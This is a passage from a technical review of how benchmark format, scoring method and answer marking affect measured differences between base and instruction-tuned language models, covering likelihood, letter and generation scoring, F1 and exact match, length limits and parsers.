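Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the base model, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the chat model. İrsoy and colleagues tried nine values of $\lambda$, in steps of one eighth, on 18 models and 21 tests. Each prompt contained one to 20 solved examples, and the prompts shown in their paper are plain text without chat templates.

All 18 models had their best average score at a $\lambda$ below 1, where $\lambda = 1$ is full instruction tuning. Mixtral 8x22B scored best as the pure base model, while the other 17 scored best as a mixture of the base and chat models. Llama-3 8B improved the most, scoring 59.4 as the base model, 58.3 as the chat model and 61.9 as an equal mixture. But all 17 mixtures had a lower win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judges replies to open-ended requests, with drops ranging from 0.9 points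 for Llama-3.3 70B to 16.6 for Llama-2 70B.

The pure base model outscored the pure chat model in nine of the 18 pairs, so even in a format that suits the base model, an alignment tax appears in only half the pairs. Within the Llama family, the base model led in all four pairs from generations 2 and 3, by up to 3.9 points, and the chat model led in all five pairs from 3.1 to 3.3. This shift fits the suggestion by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that developers came to use post-training to raise benchmark scores.

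İrsoy and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness of full instruction tuning: the model may forget what it learned in pre-training, or it may become too wordy for tests that require short answers. The marking makes wordiness a plausible cause. Eleven of the 21 tests accept only written answers, and nine of those, including the factual tests TriviaQA and Natural Questions, use a measure of word overlap called F1. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that appear in the key, with recall, the share of the key's words that appear in the answer:

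$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the key is "Canberra", the reply "Canberra" scores 100. The reply "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is also correct but scores 33. Its recall is 1, but its precision is only one fifth, because the marking program ignores "the" and counts five words, only one of which is in the key. A model that starts answering in full sentences therefore scores lower even if its answers are just as accurate.

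Wordiness can't easily explain everything, though. İrsoy and colleagues find similar trends on individual tests, and their collection includes multiple-choice tests, in which the model writes nothing. They also cite an earlier experiment in which weakening instruction tuning improved zero-shot question answering. Both points are compatible with forgetting. But a chat model may just handle plain few-shot text less well, even on multiple-choice tests, and only three of the 21 tests are classed as world knowledge.

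Forgetting and wordiness don't explain why scores peak at a blend of the two models. If post-training had only those effects, the base model should always come first, but it did so in only one of 18 cases. Post-training must also add something that raises scores on these tests, or mixing weights must help for a separate reason. Part of the lead may also be luck, since picking the best of nine blends by their test scores favours the blends over the two original models. Luck could matter for the smallest leads, such as 0.4 points for OLMo 2 13B and 0.5 for Llama-3.2 1B, but less for Llama-3 8B's lead of 2.5 points.

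A clearer test would run the same blends inside the chat template and count any reply that contains the right answer. If weakening the instruction tuning still raised scores on factual tests, forgetting would be the better explanation. The study shows that plain few-shot text often lowers chat models' scores by a few points, but it doesn't show how many facts the models lost.

### The reverse pattern in mathematics

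Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that some chat models needed examples more than base models did. With no examples in the prompt, the chat version of Llama3-70B scored far below its base model on GSM8K, a test of school math problems. Adding eight examples closed most of the gap.

| Llama3-70B on GSM8K, % solved | No examples | Eight examples |
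|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90.8 | 95.4 |
| Chat model | about 58 | 91.5 |
| Tax | 32.7 | 3.9 |

These percentages are Pass@20 scores, which count a problem as solved if at least one of 20 attempts is right. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues forced a different first token on each attempt and then always took the most likely next token. For the chat models, they sampled 20 replies at random. Forcing different first tokens makes the attempts more varied, while random replies from a chat model can be very similar, so the procedure may favour the base models. Munjal and colleagues leave using the same sampling method for both to future work, and they make no claim about which part of instruction tuning caused the gap.

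Examples didn't help every base model either, since four of the eight scored lower on GSM8K with them. On another mathematics test, the base version of Qwen3-14B led the chat version by 10.8 points with one marking program but by only 0.8 with another. The study is therefore weak evidence about lost ability, and it didn't test factual recall. It does show that testers can't assume examples help only the base model.

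### ListQA and prompts chosen by model type

In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) deliberately prompted base and chat models differently. Their test has 9,045 questions, each requiring a list of three to ten facts. Base models received solved examples in a minimal chat template, and chat models received only instructions and the question. They argue that a base model without examples might fail because it doesn't follow the requested format, even if it has the facts.

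The chat model scored higher in all three pairs. The score, an F1 based on a model's judgment of each list item, rose from 4.9 to 8.3 for Qwen 3.5 9B, from 8.6 to 13.4 for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B and from 9.1 to 16.0 for Gemma 4 31B. The comparison includes neither chat models with examples nor base models without them, so it does not isolate the effect of the training stage, although Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran say it does.

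The base models' lists were also formatted less consistently. Qwen 3.5 9B mixed two list styles in 34.0% of its replies before instruction tuning and in 11.0% after it. The scoring program splits each reply into items before scoring them, so some of the gain may come from more consistent formatting. The results are evidence against a large factual cost in these models, but they don't show that post-training added facts.

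### Four ways to deal with format effects

The most informative remedy is to run a full grid. The base model gets plain-text prompts with and without examples. The chat model gets the same two formats, plus three that use its chat template: the question alone, the examples in one turn, and the examples as separate turns. These seven runs per test show readers which choice of format produces a tax. However, the grid doesn't yield a single number, and a careless or partisan reader can still pick the two results that suit them.

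Using each model's best format gives a single number, and it comes closest to measuring recoverable knowledge. But the highest of several scores is partly due to luck. Suppose five formats are equally good for a model with 50% accuracy on 817 questions. If their errors were unrelated, the best of the five scores would exceed the true accuracy by about 2.0 points on average. If each pair of formats disagreed on 10% of the questions, which is more realistic, the excess would be about 0.9 points. Trying five formats on the chat model and only one on the base model would therefore hide a small alignment tax.

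To avoid this, the tester can choose the format on half the questions and report the score on the other half. Both models should also get a similar number of tries. İrsoy and colleagues did a version of this by taking each model's highest score over several prompts and scoring methods. They treated all the models alike, which limits the bias in comparisons, but they used the same questions to choose the prompt and scoring method and to report the score.

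Going further and crediting a model with every question it gets right under at least one format would inflate its score. On a four-option test, a model that guesses independently under each of five formats will be right at least once on $1 - 0.75^5$, or 76%, of the questions it has to guess.

Averaging over formats avoids having to pick the best one, but the result depends on which formats are included. In the invented example, the base model averages 62.5 over its two formats and the chat model 68, a gain of 5.5 points that matches none of the three earlier results. An average is useful for testing how a model performs across varied prompts, but it is a poor measure of knowledge because a bad format lowers the score without removing any facts from the model.

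Soft-prompt tuning replaces the search for a good wording with a short training run. A model turns each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. The tester puts ten extra vectors in front of the question and adjusts them on the test's training questions, without changing the model's weights. Erkan reports that about 80 training steps are enough, which takes around a minute and a half for a model with 7 billion parameters.

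During this training, Erkan tracks whether the reply has the required format and whether it contains the right answer in any format. The share of well-formatted replies rose to between 90% and 100%, while the share with the right answer stayed flat. The method also left a smaller gap between base and post-trained models than zero-shot or three-shot prompts did. One would expect this if much of the original gap came from format.

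Ten vectors have little room to store new facts, so the method is less likely than fine-tuning the whole model before a test to restore knowledge that post-training erased. It needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models, and training questions in the same format as the test. The evidence so far comes from the method's own developers. On open-ended questions, their measure of knowledge accepts a right answer anywhere in the reply, so it can credit a base model that gives several answers and happens to include the correct one.

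## Choosing how to score: option likelihoods, chosen letters or written answers

There are three common ways to score a model on a multiple-choice question. Likelihood scoring takes the option whose full text has the highest probability, letter scoring takes the most probable of the letters A to D, and generation scoring marks the answer the model writes. The same model's scores can differ by ten or twenty points between these methods, and post-training disturbs each one differently.

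### The formulas

For likelihood scoring, the tester places each option in turn after the question and reads off the probability of every token in it. If $q$ is the prompt and the option $a$ consists of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the summed log-probability is

$$L_{\text{sum}}(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

The option with the highest summed log-probability counts as the model's answer. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so extra tokens can't raise the sum, which puts long options at a disadvantage. Many testers therefore use the mean over the option's $n$ tokens, $L_{\text{mean}}(a) = L_{\text{sum}}(a)/n$.

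The two versions can disagree. Suppose the true option has eight tokens with a log-probability of −1.0 each, and a false option has three tokens at −1.5 each.

| | True option, 8 tokens | False option, 3 tokens | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −8.0 | −4.5 | False option |
| Mean per token | −1.0 | −1.5 | True option |

As a complete string, the false option is about 33 times as probable ($e^{3.5}$), but only because it is short. The mean can also be unfair, because it favours long options with predictable endings, such as a full name whose later tokens are almost certain after the first.

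For letter scoring, the prompt lists the options with their letters, and the tester looks only at the next token:

$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} p(\ell \mid q, \text{options})$$

Length no longer matters, but the model must be able to connect a letter with the text beside it.

In generation scoring, the model writes a reply $y_i$ to each of $N$ questions. A marking rule $m$ compares each reply with the key $k_i$ and gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i m(y_i, k_i)$. The prompt may or may not show the options.

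Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, describe two further corrections for likelihood scoring. One divides the sum by the number of characters instead of tokens. The other subtracts the log-probability that the same option has after the bare word "Answer:", without the question:

$$L_{\text{PMI}}(a) = \log p(a \mid q) - \log p(a \mid \text{"Answer:"})$$

This measures how much the question raises the option's probability, which helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase. For example, "Whirlpool bath" is less probable than "Bathtub" even without a question. Gu and colleagues tried all four versions on 15 base models and chose one for each of ten tests, such as the per-character version for MMLU. They avoid the per-character version on a yes-or-no test because "yes" would gain a small advantage from having one more letter than "no".

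In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 write up to four different answers to each TruthfulQA question, then compared several ways of scoring them to pick the best. An automatic judge found the pick true for 48.2% of questions using the sum of token log-probabilities, 52.8% using the mean per token and 58.3% using the probability of the answer's letter. The model and its candidate answers were the same each time. If a tester had scored a base model with sums and its chat version with letters, a ten-point gain could have come from the scoring alone.

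### How post-training disturbs each score

Preference training rewards complete, friendly replies, so it can make the terse wording of an answer key less likely. A chat model may give "Canberra" a lower probability than the base model did because it now gives a higher one to "The capital of Australia is Canberra". This affects likelihood scoring only if it changes the order of the options, and "Canberra" still ranks first if the probability of "Sydney" falls just as much.

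However, the scores of options of different lengths may fall by different amounts. The two invented cases below show how the ranking of the options can then change without any loss of knowledge. In one, every token becomes less probable by the same amount. In the other, only the first token does, because the model now tends to start with other words.

| Invented example | Sum, true against false | Mean, true against false |
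|---|---|---|
| True option has 8 tokens, false has 3: before | −4.0 against −4.5 | −0.5 against −1.5 |
| After every token loses 0.5 | −8.0 against −6.0 (now wrong) | −1.0 against −2.0 |
| True option has 2 tokens, false has 8: before | −2.0 against −9.6 | −1.0 against −1.2 |
| After the opening token loses 4.0 | −6.0 against −13.6 | −3.0 against −1.7 (now wrong) |

An option's summed log-probability can be misleading when the loss is spread over all its tokens, and the mean can be misleading when the loss is at the start. A tester who computes both has reason to doubt an alignment tax that appears under only one of them.

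The closest evidence that tuning shifts the probabilities of opening tokens comes from a mathematics test. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma4-31B on GSM8K. It reports that the tuned model gave its most probable opening token an average probability of 0.995, and its twentieth most probable about three in ten million. The base model spread its probability more evenly. When the experimenters forced the tuned model to begin with one of its less probable tokens, it still solved almost as many problems. An improbable opening is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the answer, but the test didn't measure how much preference training changes the ranking of short factual answers.

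Letter scoring has a related weakness. A chat model may put nearly all its probability on openings such as "The" or "Sure" and almost none on the four letters. The program still picks the most probable letter, even if its probability is one in a million. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) separates two failures that can both produce a low score. The model may never start to answer in the requested form, or it may do so and pick the wrong candidate. The paper treats only the first as a problem of format or instruction-following.

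Generation scoring comes closest to what a user sees, but post-training changes the length and style of replies, and either change may cause a marking program to reject right answers. Probability can also be split between several wordings of the right answer. For example, a correct reply might start with "Saint" (probability 0.30) or "St" (0.25), while a wrong one starts with a token at 0.40. A model that always picks the most probable token will then give the wrong answer, even though the right answer has a total probability of 0.55.

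*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) finds such splits mainly in small models and base models, while larger chat models usually concentrate their probability on one wording. Post-training could therefore raise the score for written answers without adding facts, and so hide a loss. In the same paper, when a model started with a wrong token, that token's average probability stayed near 0.3 in base models of every size, but in chat models it rose from about 0.31 at one billion parameters to between 0.49 and 0.57 at 70 billion and above. Several random samples would therefore probably recover fewer of the right answers from a large chat model than from its base model.

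### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often letter scoring misreports a chat model's choice. They instructed six models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter, then used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each written reply.

| Chat model on MMLU | First token and text disagree | Score by first token | Score by text |
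|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9 | 41.0 |

The more often a model's letter probabilities disagreed with its written answers, the more letter scoring underrated the model. Letter scoring could also hide a failure. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so it scored zero there on written answers, but it still got some credit when scored by letter probabilities.

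The follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found a larger gap. Gemma-7B-Instruct scored 30.2 on MMLU when judged by its first token, barely above the 25 expected from guessing, and 50.8 when judged by its written answer. Gemma usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so the letter came a few tokens later. If the base model had scored 50, alignment would appear to lower the score by about 20 points under letter scoring and not at all under generation scoring.

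These results are dated, since the models are from 2023 and early 2024, but some later models still showed the gap. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight instruction-tuned models with and without an answer stem, a fixed phrase placed at the start of the model's reply. The stem, "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", raised Gemma-2-9B's letter-based MMLU score from 33.9 to 72.1. Adding an instruction to answer only with one of the options raised this model's score almost as much, to 70.2, but lowered the scores of some other models.

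For Llama-3.1-8B, the most probable first token was a valid letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions without the stem, and on 99.3% with it. Its letter score rose only from 63.1 to 68.4, because the letters were mostly ranked in a sensible order even when their probabilities were low. This was not the case for Gemma-2-9B. On three other tests, Cappelletti and colleagues also compared letter scoring with written answers, which another model classified. Adding the stem brought the letter scores closer to the written-answer scores, and sometimes above them.

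Other models show little or no gap. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose the moral of a fable. On a sample of 100 fables, Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.0% by the first token it wrote and 71.0% by its letter probabilities, and GPT-4o scored 83.0% and 81.5%. This check is weaker than Wang and colleagues' check because it doesn't follow the reply beyond its first token. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek V3 scored 70.6% with one solved example and 50.4% without it, mainly because many of its replies no longer had a valid format.

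*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models on questions about 240 reading passages. The letters the models chose matched their written answers wherever a program could extract a written answer. The scoring failed on a more complicated prompt, which quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would get it right, choosing from five numbers. The models answered the quoted question first, so the token the program read was usually a letter instead of a number.

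The program still produced a forecast by rescaling the tiny probabilities of the five numbers to add up to one. Averaged over the three models, these forecasts predicted the readers' success no better than chance, with a ranking score of 0.49 where chance gives 0.50. Adding an answer stem raised the score to 0.62. The gap between first-token probabilities and written answers depends on the model and the prompt, and recent models can show it too.

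### Checking how much probability the options have

Guo and colleagues recommend a check that needs no answer key. The tester adds up the probabilities of all the permitted first tokens, before any rescaling:

$$\mu = \sum_{t \in T} p(t \mid \text{prompt})$$

For an ordinary letter test, $T$ contains A, B, C and D. Guo and colleagues treat a median below 0.5 as a warning, because the model then usually puts most of its probability outside $T$. In one set of forecasts by Qwen3-4B, the median was about $10^{-15}$. When the median is low, the tester should try a stem or compare the letters with written answers, though the score may still be useful, as it was for Llama-3.1-8B.

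The same check is necessary after adding the stem. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports an experiment in which models chose a number. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave valid bare numbers a total probability of less than one in 10,000, even though the experimenters had supplied the start of its reply. The space before the letter can also affect measured accuracy. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines whether the space should be a separate token or part of the letter's token, and Guo and colleagues cite accuracy changes of up to 11% from such details.

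Rescaling is still in use. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which studies models' answers to survey questions, takes the 20 most probable first tokens from the model's interface, keeps the valid letters and rescales their probabilities. If none of the 20 is a valid letter, it gives every option the same probability. On a factual test, this would turn a formatting failure into a blind guess, and the final score would not show that this had happened.

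### Likelihood ranking across 95 models

The broadest comparison of the procedures, *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, covers 95 base and instruction-tuned models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters. It deliberately excludes reasoning models. Its 88,910 questions come from ten tests, including MMLU-Pro, the science tests ARC and SciQ, and TruthfulQA.

The experimenters scored each model in two ways. For the prompted score, the model received the question and its options and wrote up to 15 tokens, and a program searched that text for the chosen answer. For the statement score, another language model turned each option into a full sentence, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" or "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The tested model received each sentence without the question or the other options, and the sentence with the highest mean log-probability per token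 counted as its answer. Two model judges checked a sample of 900 sentences and rated 99% of them as keeping the meaning of the original question and answer.

Statement scores rose slowly with model size, stayed within a fairly narrow range (65% to 85% on SciQ), and hardly changed with instruction tuning. Prompted scores rose steeply with size. Small models scored lower with prompts than with statements, while large models scored much higher. Prompted scores overtook statement scores at a smaller model size in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

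The paper's explanation is that instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to express its existing preferences in the requested answer format. If so, a chat model's higher test score is weak evidence that it has kept all its facts, because better answering technique could raise the score even if the model had lost some. The nearly unchanged statement scores would be better evidence against a large loss.

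However, the statement score may be too insensitive to detect a factual cost. It improved only slowly across a thousandfold range of model sizes, even though larger models usually know many more facts, so it may respond just as weakly when a model loses facts. The average score difference between a model's top two sentences was also close to zero. This is partly because the competing sentences share most of their words and the score is a mean over the whole sentence, which gives the few words that differ little weight.

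By contrast, the prompted scores may exaggerate what instruction tuning adds. The base models had no solved examples to follow, and the program marked a reply wrong if it contained more than one answer, for instance because the model had repeated the list of options, as base models are prone to do.

A control experiment on 51 of the models used ordinary likelihood scoring, with the question and all the options in the prompt. These scores rose with model size much as the prompted scores did, and the slopes did not differ significantly ($p = 0.58$), though the two kinds of score correlated only moderately, at 0.54. Whether the prompt includes the options may therefore matter more than whether the tester reads probabilities or text. A paper that reports "likelihood scoring" should state whether the prompt included the options.

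### The OLMES rule

Gu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI wrote OLMES, the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard, because evaluators often publish scores without stating such choices. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science test, one leaderboard gave Llama 2 13B 59.4% and Llama 3 8B 60.2%, while Meta reported 67.6% and 78.6%. The leaderboard scored the text of the options, whereas Meta used letters, and this difference widened Llama 3 8B's lead from less than one point to eleven.

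Under the standard, testers run each model on both a completion version and a multiple-choice version, with five solved examples in each, and report the better score. In the completion version, the model doesn't see the list of options, and the tester compares the likelihoods of the answers themselves. In the multiple-choice version, the model sees the list, and the tester compares the likelihoods of the option letters.

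Neither letters nor completions suit every model. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of the 15 base models scored close to chance with letters but above it with completions, while Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with completions. Gu and colleagues followed one model through its training and found that its letter scores on MMLU stayed at chance for about the first 400 billion tokens, then overtook its completion scores. Completions can't sensibly assess an option like "none of the above", because the prompt leaves out the alternatives.

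*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later model family from the same institute, applies this rule to its base models. The rule needs care in comparisons with chat models, because Gu and colleagues did not design it for them. For example, suppose a base model scores 45% with completions and 30% with letters, while a chat model scores 43% and 55%. Using each model's better score shows a gain of ten points, from 45% to 55%, but using completions alone shows a loss of two. Post-training has taught the chat model to use letters, and the rule counts this skill as knowledge. Testers who follow OLMES should therefore publish both scores for both models.

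OLMES also samples only 1,000 questions from most large tests, though it uses all of MMLU. With 1,000 questions, 50% accuracy and 25% disagreement between the models, a loss must reach 3.1 points to be significant. That is precise enough to rank very different models but not to detect a small loss of factual accuracy.

Reporting multiple-choice tests separately from tests with generated answers shows differences that a single average can hide. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the base model Qwen3 8B leads Olmo 3 7B by 78.8 to 66.4 on multiple-choice tests in science and mathematics, but trails it by 71.1 to 72.5 on question-answering tests with generated answers. The questions differ as well as the scoring, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring procedure.

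### What each procedure can claim

Letter scoring shows that a model can recognise the right answer among the options on display. Some of its marks come from guessing. If a model guesses blindly on every question whose answer it doesn't know, and there are $m$ options, the share it really recognises is

$$\frac{S - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

where $S$ is the score as a fraction.

Likelihood scoring without visible options shows that the model assigns a higher likelihood to the true wording than to certain false ones, but not that it would ever produce that wording. In the first toy example, the true option had a total log-probability of −8.0, so the model would write exactly those words about once in 3,000 attempts. The result also depends on the false options, which may be easy to reject or may be recognizable as false from their wording, as some in TruthfulQA are.

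A correct written answer to a question without options shows that a model can state a fact unaided. This is the strongest of the three claims, but a failure is harder to interpret, because another prompt might have produced the right answer. If the prompt shows the options, a written answer is again only evidence of recognition. This applies to the text scores of Wang and colleagues, whose prompts included the options.

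A tester can work backwards from the claim to the procedure.

| Claim about the chat model | Procedure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Users get fewer right answers from it | Written answers, no options, the prompt that users would write | Report abstentions separately |
| It recognises fewer right answers | Letters, with the same stem for both models | Total probability of the letters |
| It prefers the true wording less often | Likelihood of the options' texts | Same correction for both models, with sum and mean both reported |
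| It has lost facts | Written answers under several reasonable prompts, with letters as a cross-check | Questions that either model gained or lost |

Only the last claim is about recoverable knowledge, and a single run is not enough to establish it. If a commercial model can be scored only on its written answers, the base model should be scored that way too.

### Reporting the tax under all three

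To compare the procedures fairly, a tester needs questions that still make sense without their options. The tester has to drop "Which of the following is a noble gas?", because several answers would be right once the options are removed. The table gives invented results for 2,000 suitable questions with four options each. If the two models disagree on a quarter of the questions, each tax has a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points.

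| Invented example, % correct | Base model | Chat model | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, sum | 55 | 51 | 4 |
| Likelihood, mean per token | 58 | 57 | 1 |
| Letters, no stem (median probability of letters 0.96 and 0.04) | 67 | 57 | 10 |
| Letters, with stem (median 0.97 and 0.98) | 67 | 66 | 1 |
| Written answers, no options | 52 | 47 | 5 |

The ten-point loss is an artifact of format, since it almost disappears once both models start with the same stem. The four-point loss found by summing token log-probabilities shrinks to one point when they are averaged, as would happen if post-training had made every token slightly less probable. The five-point loss on written answers is larger than chance would explain. It matters to users whatever its cause, but it doesn't yet show that the model has lost the facts, because its ability to recognize correct answers has hardly changed.

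The tester can now compare the models question by question. Suppose that exactly one model writes a correct answer on a quarter of the 2,000 questions, and that the tax is five points. Then only the base model was right on 300 questions, and only the chat model on 200. If the chat model picks the right letter on 240 of the 300 it missed, then after the correction for guessing it recognises about 220 answers and fails to recognise 80. If the base model picks the right letter on 155 of the 200 it missed, the same correction leaves about 140 recognised and 60 not. The chat model therefore fails to recognise about 20 more answers than the base model, which is one point on 2,000 questions.

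In this example, about four of the five points come from answers that the chat model can recognise but got no credit for in writing. It may have failed to recall them without seeing the options, declined to answer, or given a right answer that the marking program rejected. The medical model that Chen and colleagues studied showed a similar pattern, with lower written scores but steady multiple-choice scores.

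## Marking written answers: exact match, length limits and model judges

When a model writes its answer, a program has to check it against the answer key, which is usually a name, a number or a date. A base model that has seen a few solved examples usually answers just as briefly, while a chat model tends to write a sentence. If the extra words make the program reject more right answers from the chat model than from the base model, $E$ in the first section's formula grows, and so does the measured tax.

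### One question under several marking rules

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) includes a question about the release date of the video game Amnesia: The Dark Descent, for which the answer key is "8 September 2010". Suppose the base model replies "8 September 2010" and the chat model replies "Amnesia: The Dark Descent was released on September 8, 2010", which is also correct.

| Marking rule | Base model's date | Chat model's sentence |
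|---|---|---|
| Exact match: the reply equals the key | Right | Wrong |
| Containment: the key appears somewhere in the reply | Right | Wrong |
| Word-overlap F1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Any of these, with a limit of eight tokens | Unchanged | Reply stops before the date |
| Parser that searches for day, month and year in that order | Finds the date | Finds nothing |

Before comparing the two texts, most programs normalise them by converting everything to lower case and deleting punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the". This removes the full stop and comma from the chat model's reply, but the other words remain and the day still follows the month.

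After normalisation, the chat model's sentence has nine words, three of which are in the key. Its precision is therefore one third and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.50, while the base model's reply scores 1.00. If the base model had got the year wrong and written "8 September 2011", it would still have matched two words out of three and scored 0.67, more than the chat model gets for the right date.

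The length limit fails because the date comes after seven words and a colon, which take up at least eight tokens.

A better program would convert every date to one format, such as 2010-09-08, and then look for the correct date anywhere in the reply. But looser rules can also accept wrong answers, such as "It came out in 2011, not on 8 September 2010".

### How many right answers exact match rejects

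In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), people marked 1,200 replies by four early instruction-following models that were given Wikipedia passages. They judged 961 replies right, but exact match accepted only 22% of those, and their average F1 was 0.45. Exact match accepted just one of the 239 wrong replies. Among the right replies with very low F1 scores, the most common problem was an answer more elaborate than the key, such as "yes, he is member of the band" for "yes". Others used a different form of a name, wrote "4" for "four", or gave a full date where the key had only the year.

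Newer models write more concisely when asked to, but exact match still rejects many of their right answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people mark 141 answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B to questions from three public tests. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 right answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Containment rejected 19 right answers and accepted two wrong ones.

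Neither study includes a base model, so they show how often exact match can reject right answers but not how much it adds to a tax. That depends on how much more often it rejects the chat model's right answers than the base model's. If both models could correctly answer 60 questions out of 100, and the program rejected 42% of the chat model's right answers but only 10% of the base model's, the scores would be about 35 and 54, a tax of 19 points with no loss of knowledge.

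Rejection rates do vary this much between models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) told 36 instruction-tuned models to end each reply with "Final answer:" and the answer. They then marked the replies with a conventional program and with a large language model, which agreed with human markers on 97.5% of a sample. On mathematics, the program scored Llama-3 70B 30.4 points lower than the language model did, and 29.0 of those points were lost because the program couldn't find the final answer. On tests of answering from a passage, it almost always found Gemma-3 27B's answer, but the wording differed from the key often enough to lower the score by 28.7 points. On multiple-choice questions, Gemma-3 27B lost no points, while Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 and fell about 18 places in the ranking.

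### Length limits and parsers

The largest effect of a length limit is in mathematics. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school math problems and changed only the maximum reply length in tokens.

| Limit in tokens | Replies that hit the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
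| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

A short factual answer takes far fewer tokens than a worked solution, so scores should stop rising at a lower token limit, unless a chat model reasons before answering. With reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B spent every token on reasoning, gave no final answers and scored 8.4%. On a factual test, a limit set for a base model's one-line replies could likewise make a chat model run out of tokens before it answers.

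Replies that hit the length limit don't always lose marks. Truncation is harmless if the answer comes first and the marking program reads only the beginning. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) marked the outputs of five models after 40 tokens and again after 256. On one test, Gemma 4 26B-A4B hit the lower limit in 248 of 348 replies, but no marks changed for any of the five models when the replies were allowed to continue. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that base models can hit limits more often than chat models, though at most 4.3% of their outputs did so. Researchers can check whether truncation affects a score by raising the limit and seeing whether the score changes. Verma recommends publishing the limit, the typical length of replies, the share that hit the limit and the conditions that end a reply.

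After the model stops, a parser has to find the answer in the text. Verma applied three parsers to the same replies. Measured accuracy was 90.37% with the parser that took the last number, 87.87% with the one that required a number after four hash signs, and 54.59% with the one that searched for phrases and equals signs.

Parsers often fail silently. In an evaluation of security logs, *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026), the program expected the label "THREAT_TYPE" and the model wrote "Threat Type". The program found no answer, raised no error and counted the item as a misclassification.

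Using the same parser for a chat model and a base model may be unfair. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) takes the last number from a chat model's reply, because the model may begin with "I would say", but the first number from a base model's, because the prompt makes the reply begin with the answer. On a factual test, taking the last number could lower the score of a base model that goes on to write and answer a second question.

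Testers can check a parser by reading a sample of replies. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a check of 500 responses in which its parser found an answer 98.7% of the time and had a false-positive rate of 0.9%. But the study leaves unreadable replies out of its accuracy figures. Some of those replies consisted of contradictory answers or endless repetition, so leaving them out can hide a real failure if one model produces more of them.

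### An apparent collapse and a real loss

Yuan's experiment contains both a false loss and a real one. It began with a version of Qwen3.5-4B that had already been through fine-tuning on example answers about company filings. Yuan then trained it on preferences with the length-normalised form of DPO from the first section, plus a retention term that penalises any fall in the probability of the preferred reply:

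$$-\log\sigma(m) \;-\; 0.5\,\ell(y_w|x)$$

Here $m$ is the preference margin and $\ell$ is the preferred reply's mean log-probability per token. Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds, for 180 steps each, and tested the model on three tasks of 160 items each. The first task was to extract a company's stock symbol, a section number and a filing date from a passage, the second was to write a call to a software tool, and the third was to assign a query to one of five categories.

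The extraction scores given earlier, 61.6% with strict matching and 98.8% with lenient matching, are averages over the eight runs when the preference margin first reached 3, about halfway through training. In the run Yuan examined most closely, 69 of the 72 rejected answers differed from the key only in the form of the section number, such as "7A" for "Item 7A". Under strict matching, such differences looked like a collapse from the starting model's score, which was 97.5% with lenient matching.

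Researchers can explain away bad results by writing a new marking rule after they see the scores. Yuan wrote the lenient rule after seeing the apparent collapse in pilot runs, but finalized it before running six of the eight seeds, and it affects only section numbers. By the end of training, strict matching would still have rejected about 9% of the extraction answers because of their section numbers.

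| Task | Start | End | Change | 90% interval | Shown to be within five points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −1.80 to 0.86 | Yes |
| Tool call | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −5.31 to −1.95 | No |
| Choice of category | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −34.92 to −25.47 | No |

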